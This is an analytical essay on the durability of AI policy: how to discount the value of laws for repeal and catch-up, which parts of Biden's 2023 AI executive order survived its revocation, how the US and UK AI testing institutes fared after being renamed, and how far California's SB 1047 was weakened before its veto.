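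Assumptions about how many years of impact to credit to a law or campaign vary widely. Founders Pledge estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, brought rules on American coal plants forward by 18 months. An estimate of the value of US ballot measures on farm animals used four years, partly to match the political cycle, and its author meant the figure to be conservative. For corporate pledges on animal welfare, Animal Charity Evaluators used an average of 5.6 years and a range of 1.6 to 14, but an estimate for The Humane League's campaigns came to one year.

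This disagreement is partly about what would have happened if The Humane League had not campaigned. The one-year estimate assumed that other organisations still would have. In the model, other active groups raise the catch-up rate, so the credit for one group's work can be small even if the movement as a whole achieved a lot.

Phased rules need another correction. A campaign might bring the final stage of a reform forward by four years without moving its start date. If compliance rises in a straight line, the gain is equivalent to two years at full strength, because compliance at the start is the same either way. An evaluator who looked only at the completion date would count four years, twice the actual gain.

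The dispute over whether to use 5, 50 or 100 years matters less over a short horizon. In the two-rate model, these averages correspond to combined rates of 20, 2 and 1 per cent a year, which yield about 4.3, 9.1 and 9.5 counterfactual years over the first ten years. Moving from 5 to 50 roughly doubles the value of a win over that decade, but moving from 50 to 100 adds only 5 per cent. Over a century the totals are 5, 43 and 63, so the dispute matters much more for valuing a permanent ban on battery cages than for valuing a rule for today's AI models.

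Speed-ups and steady rates also place the benefits in different years. A five-year speed-up provides no benefit in years six to ten. A combined rate of 20 per cent has the same long-run total but leaves about 1.2 counterfactual years in that period. The choice of model therefore matters if a rule's critical period, the years when it would matter most, is likely to come then.

An early estimate for taxes on sugary drinks shows how long horizons can inflate a result. The researchers divided the number of years in which a jurisdiction repealed its tax by the total number of years in which such taxes existed, which gave a reversal rate of 0.5 per cent a year. Small allowances for human extinction and unforeseen events raised the total annual rate to about 0.7 per cent. Because the estimate had no end date and assumed a growing burden of diabetes, the total benefits were 344 times those of the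 first year. The researchers later replaced the estimate with a deeper report.

Counting repeals is a good way to estimate the chance that an AI law will be reversed, but AI laws are too new for the estimate to be reliable. Ten laws observed for two years each provide 20 law-years of evidence, so one repeal would give a rate of 5 per cent a year, and a second would double it.

A law can also become obsolete while it stays on the books, and *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* adds this to a standard model of how legislatures make policy. The two-rate model can include it as a third rate, d, the share of the yearly benefit that the policy loses each year as the world changes. With d at 5 per cent, the state AI law in the example yields 3.9 years instead of 4.6 before any allowance for delay, dilution or enforcement. The three rates may not be independent, because an outdated law also gives legislators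 a reason to reopen it.

### Estimates for AI policy

Advocates of AI safety laws sometimes argue that lobbying Congress is worthwhile because its decisions will last long enough to matter in the critical period. This argument assumes that the decisions are durable, but the assumption can't be used in a calculation without a rate of reversal.

Neyman made one of the more explicit calculations in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. It appeared in October 2025, when Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on the safety of large AI models, announced that he was running for Congress. Neyman estimated that electing him would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. He thought the risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made wise rather than unwise decisions,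 that Congress had about 10 per cent of the government's influence, and that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He multiplied these figures, then doubled the result to include the chance that Bores would later hold a more powerful office.

The chain includes no separate factor for the chance that a later Congress repeals or weakens the laws that Bores helps to pass. Neyman may have allowed for this when he chose 2 per cent, in which case a further discount would count the same loss twice. If he did not, and if all the value came through laws like the one in the worked example, keeping 1.3 years out of ten would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 38,000. That discount would be too large, because a member of Congress can defend a law against repeal or help to pass it again, which lowers the hazard rate and raises the catch-up rate. Neyman also expected about half of Bores's impact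 to come from other routes, such as a cabinet post.

*Epistemic spot check*, a review of Neyman's calculation, rebuilt only the first half, the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning. It estimated with 50% confidence that one extra percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000. The review left the second half, the effect of legislators on laws and of laws on risk, for later. Elections provide far more data than AI laws do, so a model of the second half would probably be even less certain.

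The campaign group ControlAI gave a probability for a much larger win in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A commenter objected that the only support for the headline was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling". Even if the 10 per cent figure were reliable, it would cover only the chance of obtaining the ban. If the ban then had a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years without interruption, so the chance of obtaining it and keeping it for a decade would be under 4 per cent. Counterfactual years are a poor measure for such a policy, because a ban that lapses after six years may be worth much less than six tenths of one that lasts ten.

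## What outlived the revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025. Most of the order's main measures continued in some form, but the one aimed most directly at catastrophic risk did not. A model that treats a policy as either in place or gone would count nothing after the revocation, so it would leave out the measures that continued.

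### What Biden ordered

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of those pages set tasks for federal agencies, with deadlines of between 30 and 365 days. The Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies report on their most powerful models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI and on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had 150 days to set rules for agencies' own use of AI, including a chief AI officer in each agency. Other parts covered a research-computing pilot, the screening of synthetic DNA orders and a drive to hire AI specialists.

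Because the deadlines were short, agencies finished most one-off tasks while Biden was still in office. NIST's 270-day deadline fell in July 2024, almost six months before the revocation. In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed every task due in the first year, more than 100 in all. That was the administration's own count of completed tasks, and it didn't measure whether the actions worked.

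Follow-on tasks were more vulnerable to the revocation because their deadlines ran from the completion of earlier ones. Biden allowed 240 days for a report on labelling AI-generated content, another 180 for guidance based on it, and 180 more for instructions on labelling the government's own material. If officials had used all that time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after the revocation. Agencies also had to review their data for anything that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. On the same assumption, that review would have been due two days after the revocation.

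### How the order ended

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148. That order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reprints the list, in which the AI order is one line. The text gives no reason specific to AI.

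Revoking an order withdraws the president's instructions but does not automatically undo what agencies did while following them. Trump therefore told two White House councils to review all actions taken under the 78 documents he had revoked. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which dealt only with AI. It required three senior advisers to identify actions under Biden's order that might obstruct American dominance in AI, and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. Until that was done, officials had to grant every available exemption. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which would have been unnecessary if the revocation had cancelled them.

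Some of the legal powers behind the order also remained. Biden had relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, when he told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress that he had revoked Biden's order but that the emergency remained in effect. If it is still in force, a later president could use it to restart the cloud rules without a new law.

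### The reporting duty

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that later reappeared in state laws. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed.

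Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies would begin sending the government their safety test results. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January. By September it had received initial answers from major developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

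The bureau then proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions about their security, who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming. The red-teaming would include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

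The bureau published the proposal more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, leaving 101 days to finish the rule before Biden's term ended. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a tracker of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalised, although its summary is based on a copy from November 2024. A final rule would have been harder to remove, since an agency usually has to consult the public again before repealing one.

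The government therefore got answers to a survey but not the continuing reports that Biden had ordered. Those answers date from early 2024, so they are of little use for understanding the models of 2026. The knowledge that the bureau can run such a survey within three months is more useful. The Defense Production Act lets the president request information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a future administration could repeat the survey as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

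The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The final text rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reported that Trump delayed signing for nearly two weeks because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

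Officials may still put pressure on companies to take part. Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Biden's order required companies to report during training or even before it, but officials would have relied largely on the companies' own accounts of their tests. Under the 2026 framework, officials can test the model itself, but only if the company agrees and the model is nearly ready for release. The framework's benchmark for choosing models also focuses on cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's reporting requirement covered biological weapons and self-replication too.

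In the two-rate model, the 2026 framework counts as catch-up, not as a surviving part of the 2023 order. It came more than 16 months after the revocation, and Mondaq attributes the change of approach to new models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The government would probably have reacted to those models even if Biden had never signed the order.

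There is a stronger case that the voluntary testing agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, survived the revocation. By the time Trump signed the 2026 order, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

### Rules for the government's own AI

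OMB replaced its two memoranda on 3 April 2025. The main replacement, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's access to public services. Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. As before, agencies can waive these requirements. OMB dropped the specific duties, requested by Biden, to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

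M-25-21 also told agencies to keep their chief AI officer or name one. The post was easy to keep because many agencies had given the title to someone who already held another senior job, such as chief information officer. The title alone is weak evidence of how much authority or time that person has for AI.

Agencies also continued to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based the reporting requirement on a law, the Advancing American AI Act, as well as Biden's order and the first memorandum. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the same law but replaces Biden's order with one that Trump signed in December 2020, and the old memorandum with M-25-21.

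Federal agencies' lists of their AI uses survived the revocation, but Biden's order deserves little credit for them, since Trump's 2020 order already required them and Congress had put that requirement into law. At most, Biden deserves credit for the extra detail he asked agencies to report about managing risks.

### Guidance, computing and DNA screening

NIST published its generative AI guidance in July 2024. The revocation did not withdraw it, and companies can still use it. But it was always voluntary, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that the guidance accompanies. The revocation did more damage to NIST's red-teaming guidance. Biden had told companies to report the results of tests based on it, and without that duty they have less reason to follow it.

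The research-computing pilot opened in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. It gives academic researchers access to computers, data and software that federal agencies and companies already own. The 2025 Action Plan supported making it a lasting operation. The pilot fitted Trump's aim of increasing American AI research, and companies contributed to it voluntarily.

The future of DNA screening is less certain. Screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, so that nobody obtains the genes of a dangerous pathogen. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework for suppliers, and agencies that fund research were to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 Trump kept the aim of screening but gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed that August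 without a new version, leaving suppliers and funders unsure which standard would apply. Even the original framework gave suppliers only a weak incentive to screen, because it affected only buyers with federal funding.

### Did staff and assets last longer than duties?

Lowande and Poznansky's results suggest that the order's staff and assets should have outlasted its rules. One order can't test a statistical pattern, but the reporting duty did end while the computing pilot continued, as their results would predict. The pilot is a weak example of a durable asset, though, because it mostly provided access to existing computers.

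The other parts fit less well. The rules for agencies were a continuing duty, yet OMB kept much of their content. Hiring was supposed to be hard to undo, but new federal employees usually serve one or two years of probation, when they are easier to dismiss. In February 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government, which put specialists hired under Biden's order at particular risk. Biden had also relied on the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, to help with recruitment. Trump turned that team into the Department of Government Efficiency's operating arm the day he revoked the AI order.

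Two other features explain the pattern better. The parts that continued were ones the new administration wanted, or they had a legal basis outside the order. The reporting duty also had such a basis, in the Defense Production Act, but that law allows the president to demand information without requiring him to. An administration that disliked the duty could stop asking for the information. By contrast, the law behind the yearly lists requires agencies to produce them.

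### The surviving share

About two thirds of the order survived, counting each of its six main parts equally. Each part scores 1 in the table if it continued, 0 if it lapsed and 0.5 if officials weakened it or left it waiting for a replacement. The last two columns weight the parts by a rough estimate of how much each might have reduced catastrophic risk. These weights are judgements, and no study has measured them.

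| Part of the order | State after revocation | Score by count | Weight for catastrophic risk | Share of risk benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty on developers | Lapsed | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| DNA screening | Awaiting replacement | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| NIST guidance | Published and available | 1 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | Replaced, partly weakened | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | 1 | 5% | 1 |
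| Research-computing pilot | Continued | 1 | 5% | 1 |

By count, 4 of 6 points (67 per cent) survive, but the share is 30 per cent when weighted for catastrophic risk. NIST's guidance scores 1 in the first calculation because the documents exist, but 0.5 in the second because companies no longer have to report tests based on them.

Both calculations depend on the uncertain state of DNA screening. If it has in effect lapsed, the surviving shares fall to 58 and 20 per cent. If a replacement works as well as the original would have, they rise to 75 and 40 per cent. Changing the weight on the reporting duty affects the second share by a similar amount. That share is 42 per cent if the duty gets 30 per cent of the total weight and 18 per cent if it gets 70 per cent, with the other weights scaled in proportion.

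The two figures differ because the order's many easy tasks were not its most valuable ones. An agency could write guidance or name an officer in a few months with little opposition. Making companies disclose their training plans required a formal rule and gave the industry a reason to object. This part therefore took longest and was the least likely to appeal to a president who wanted fewer burdens on AI companies. Counting all the order's 100 or more tasks would widen the gap, because most were reports or guidance that agencies had already completed.

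## Do AI safety institutes keep their capacity when they are renamed?

The AI Safety Institute that grew out of Biden's order is still open, under its third name. It still belongs to NIST and tests AI models, so Lewis would have counted it as a surviving agency, along with Britain's renamed institute. But in November 2026 the American centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, while the British government had just promised its institute another £120 million. A survival curve would not show this difference, so an evaluator has to look at what each institute can still do.

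### Six measures

Six things largely determine how much a testing institute can do:

- staff, meaning how many skilled testers it has and whether they have a permanent head
- budget, after inflation
- access to unreleased models, early enough for a finding to affect the release
- published work, such as evaluations and technical guidance
- legal basis, which may be a statute or only a minister's decision
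- independence, meaning how hard it is for politicians to pick its leaders or hold back its findings

Outsiders can check an institute's budget, legal basis and publications, but they see little of its testing. Judging by public evidence alone will probably exaggerate the loss of capacity when an institute publishes less. It can also miss a loss if reports keep appearing but the testers now get each model only days before release.

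### The American centre, year by year

The Commerce Department opened the institute in November 2023. Congress gave it $10 million for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its funding has fallen slightly each year after inflation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of a model from each company.

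The institute was first renamed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. Investing News Network reported that his department told the centre to help companies write voluntary standards, evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

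Much of the old work fitted the new list. Later in 2025 the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, with leading American models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, said in January 2026 that the centre had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Seven months after the renaming, the centre's emphasis had changed, but its budget was the same, its agreements were still in force and it was still publishing reports.

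The visible losses began in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started running the centre for the department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

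In May the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's order on voluntary testing. Unnamed sources described both instructions in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, and said the centre was still testing models internally.

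The halt looked temporary, but it outlasted the reason officials gave for it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its testing framework in August. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre was still not publishing in November, although members of Congress had been asking why since the summer. Officials may regard the order as only partly carried out.

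| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | New team, largely technical | Same core work under a new name | One director dismissed, one resigned, acting head since July |
| Budget | $10m | $10m | $10m, plus part of a loan |
| Access | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements kept | Google, Microsoft and xAI added |
| Published work | Joint tests with Britain | DeepSeek evaluation | No model assessments since June |
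| Legal basis | No statute | No statute | No statute; bill through committee |
| Independence | Unit within NIST | Unit within NIST, new mission | White House officials control publication |

Access and budget both improved in 2026. Half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought the year's budget to about $15 million, according to Transformer. Access may matter more for safety, since testers can't find problems in a model they haven't seen. But the centre's results do not seem to have carried much weight. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall's office had apparently tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. It also described the centre's staff, who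 include Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to them.

### Closer to the White House

In October, when the centre already had its third name, Reuters reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to the story, about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

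Supporters of the change argue that being near the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, and that the government struggles to recruit testers because companies can easily outbid it. The centre had little say over Mythos while it was inside NIST, so its old position gave it little influence. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that the benchmarks that determine which models the June order covers are also classified.

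Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The evidence so far favours the critics, because findings have already been muted on a White House official's instruction and Congress has yet to provide the extra money that closeness to the White House might bring.

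The centre also depends on the careers of the White House officials it reports to. Trump replaced Cairncross in November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which is reviewing federal AI policy, so he may be a more powerful supervisor than Cairncross was. It is unclear whether he wants the centre to publish.

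### A statute for the centre

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. In September 2024 a House committee approved a bill to do so, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a new version, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026, and the same committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

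The bill authorises $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The lower figure came from a House rule that limits how much a bill can add for an agency, not from any estimate of what testing costs. Congress still has to appropriate the money each year and can give less, so an evaluator should not assume the centre will receive $20 million a year.

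By mid-September the full House had not voted on the bill. Obernolte hoped to combine it with ten others for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new House meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The package now included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. Any bill that has not become law when the new House meets lapses, as the 2024 version did after reaching the same stage in an election year.

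The package is harder to pass than the centre's own bill because it would also override some state AI laws, which most Democrats oppose. However, a lapse might only cause a delay. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and her party will control both chambers. In the two-rate model, the catch-up rate for this statute therefore looks high, and a campaign that gets it passed in December should claim credit for putting it in force perhaps a year or two earlier.

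The statute might also protect less than its supporters expect. Transformer argues that it would shield the centre from political influence and stop a hostile administration from sweeping it away. It would help protect the centre from closure, but Congress set up Cairncross's office by statute in 2021, and that did not keep him in his post. A law that only establishes the centre also would not prevent an official from telling it to stop publishing. A duty to publish evaluations, with an exception for dangerous details, would do more to protect publication, just as the law requiring agencies' yearly AI lists kept those lists going after the 2023 order ended. The centre's authorisation may also be temporary. PRIA, a service that summarises bills automatically, says that the section authorising the centre would end five years after enactment.

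Congress could instead give the testing to another agency. A bipartisan bill introduced in November would require developers to submit the most powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The centre would then matter less, even though the government could test more overall. Anyone estimating the value of the original win should therefore track the testing as well as the office, and should give the 2023 institute only partial credit for a review system that a different agency runs under a different law.

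### The British institute, year by year

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. An advocate who cared mainly about discrimination by algorithms lost much of the win with this change, regardless of what happened to the institute's budget.

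The institute's funding grew. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and it spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At that rate, the £240 million alone would last about three and a half years. Transformer estimated in July 2026 that the institute had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press put the funding at about eight times. The funding estimates differ mostly because only Transformer counted the American centre's loan. The staff comparison is for one date, so it can't show whether either team had grown since its renaming.

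In October 2026 the government announced the extra £120 million for the institute, which tests the most powerful models before release (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). This was less than a third of the new AI security money, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) put at at least £415 million. techUK is a trade body whose members had asked for more funding for the institute. Some of the rest pays for new bodies with related tasks, including a £40 million unit to investigate incidents caused by rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). These bodies may strengthen the institute's work or compete with it for the same few specialists.

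The companies' documents are better evidence of capacity than the budget. OpenAI published a long description of GPT-5.6 and its safety tests when it released the model, and Anthropic did the same for Mythos and Fable. Transformer found that these documents credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. The comparison is limited because companies choose what to publish, and the American centre may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. But the documents show that, more than a year after the renaming, British testers were getting unreleased American models and finding faults in them.

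Companies give the UK institute's testers access to their models voluntarily. No act of Parliament established the institute, and it has no power to make a company hand over a model or fix a fault. Access may also depend on the US government's goodwill, because a government that can put export controls on Anthropic's models could presumably keep them from British testers.

### What separates the two cases

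Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name, so that change can't explain why one institute grew and the other went quiet. The timing also suggests that renaming didn't cause the American centre's losses. The visible ones began ten months after its first renaming, and officials had halted its reports before they gave it its third name.

Both institutes' missions also shifted towards national security and away from social harms. Lutnick's hostility to regulation went further than anything in the British announcement, but the American centre kept evaluating models for the rest of 2025. The British institute is larger because it has more money, but funding doesn't explain what changed in Washington in 2026, when the American centre had more money than in 2025. Industry support doesn't explain the difference between the two either, since OpenAI lobbied to strengthen the American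 centre.

Political control is the explanation that best fits the American timeline. White House officials removed Burns, took down the announcement and stopped the reports within about three months. The British institute is also close to people in power, but this seems to have helped it. Transformer notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The difference may lie in who directs whom, as Leung brings the institute's expertise to the prime minister, whereas Cairncross told the American centre what it could publish.

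Ministers could give the British institute the same order at any time. They have had little reason to, because Britain can't decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, and the institute's test results rarely threaten anyone's commercial or political plans. In Washington, test results bear on export controls and release dates, so officials have more reason to fight over them. Britain has also had no change of ruling party since the renaming, so the institute's good record under a friendly government is weak evidence of how it would fare under a hostile one.

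### Putting a number on the loss

An evaluator can treat lost capacity like weak enforcement, by counting only a share of the full yearly benefit. A testing institute finds faults that developers then fix, advises its government, and informs the public and other researchers. Suppose that, compared with the end of 2025, the American centre keeps 80 per cent of the benefit from fixing faults, 60 per cent from advice and none from public information. These figures are judgements. If the three benefits matter equally, the centre keeps 47 per cent of its value. It keeps 66 per cent if fixing faults counts for 60 per cent of the total, advice for 30 and public information for 10, and 34 per cent if those weights are 20, 30 and 50.

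The dispute over the White House is largely about how much the centre's advice is worth. If being closer to the White House made that advice 50 per cent more valuable than it was in 2025, the equal-weight result would rise from 47 to 77 per cent. If advice stayed at 60 per cent but the centre resumed publishing, the result would rise to 80 per cent, and the administration could make that change without a new law or more money.

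## How much of a bill is lost through a veto or through amendment?

The weighted shares used to measure how much of Biden's order survived also work for bills. Legislatures publish their drafts, so an evaluator can compare them provision by provision without guessing what happens inside an agency. Deciding which draft to treat as the full bill is harder.

### Scoring a bill by its provisions

The first step is to list the provisions that would change how companies behave and give each a weight equal to its share of the bill's expected benefit, so that the weights add up to 100. Every version of the text then gets a score from 0 to 1 on each provision, where 1 is the strongest wording in any version being compared. Multiplying each score by its provision's weight and adding the results gives the version's total.

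> Share that survived = total for the later text / total for the earlier text
>
> Dilution index = 1 − share that survived

Because the strongest wording scores 1, whichever draft it comes from, the index is negative when amendments strengthen a bill.

A second person should weight and score the same texts without seeing the first person's figures. The evaluator should report the range between the two totals, which shows how much the result depends on opinions about what makes companies safer.

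Software that measures how similar two texts are can understate or overstate how much a bill has been weakened. Legislators cut the maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act by 90 per cent by removing one zero from each figure. In California's SB 1047, the first draft said the attorney general "shall commence" a case, and the last said the attorney general "may bring" one. Legislators also deleted a whole section of SB 1047 that would have made AI developers and cloud providers publish uniform price lists. Software would count that as a large change, but the section had almost nothing to do with safety.

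A different problem arises when the draft is an opening bid, because measuring from it overstates the loss. Suppose a sponsor asks for a $50 million fine, hopes for $10 million and gets $8 million. The loss is 84 per cent of the draft figure but only 20 per cent of what the sponsor hoped for. An evaluator who credited the campaign with the $50 million fine had overstated the win before anyone amended the bill. It is better to measure from the strongest text with a realistic chance of passing or, when assessing a single concession, from the last text before that concession.

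### SB 1047, from first draft to veto

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centered on an exemption from most of its duties. To qualify, a developer had to determine, before training a very large model, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, and certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the paperwork.

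Legislators amended California's SB 1047 at least eight times between March and August 2024, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and earlier drafts show. Some changes weakened the bill and others strengthened it. The April version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), protected developers who made an honest mistake about the exemption if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. A California Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. The final text moved the start of the audits to 2026.

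In August, legislators dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. They also replaced the "reasonable assurance" requirement with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that this change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain. The perjury clause had done the bill more political harm than it was worth. The start-up investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail over it, although perjury covers only statements that the speaker knows to be false.

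The Legislature last amended the bill on 22 August, so the August text is also the one Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It appears below as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), beside the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, September 2025 |
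|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Sent to a state office; not needed for exempt models | Published with redactions; must reflect reasonable care | Published; developer must follow it but largely decides its content |
| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent and yearly from 2026 | None; developer describes how it uses outside testers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, if the incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
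| Shutdown capability | Required for non-exempt models | Required | Not required |
| Duty of care and liability | No training or release at unreasonable risk; damages; courts could order a model's deletion | No use or release at unreasonable risk; damages, including punitive | No such duty; ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, 30% for repeats | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
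| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations, or similar capability | 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for most duties |

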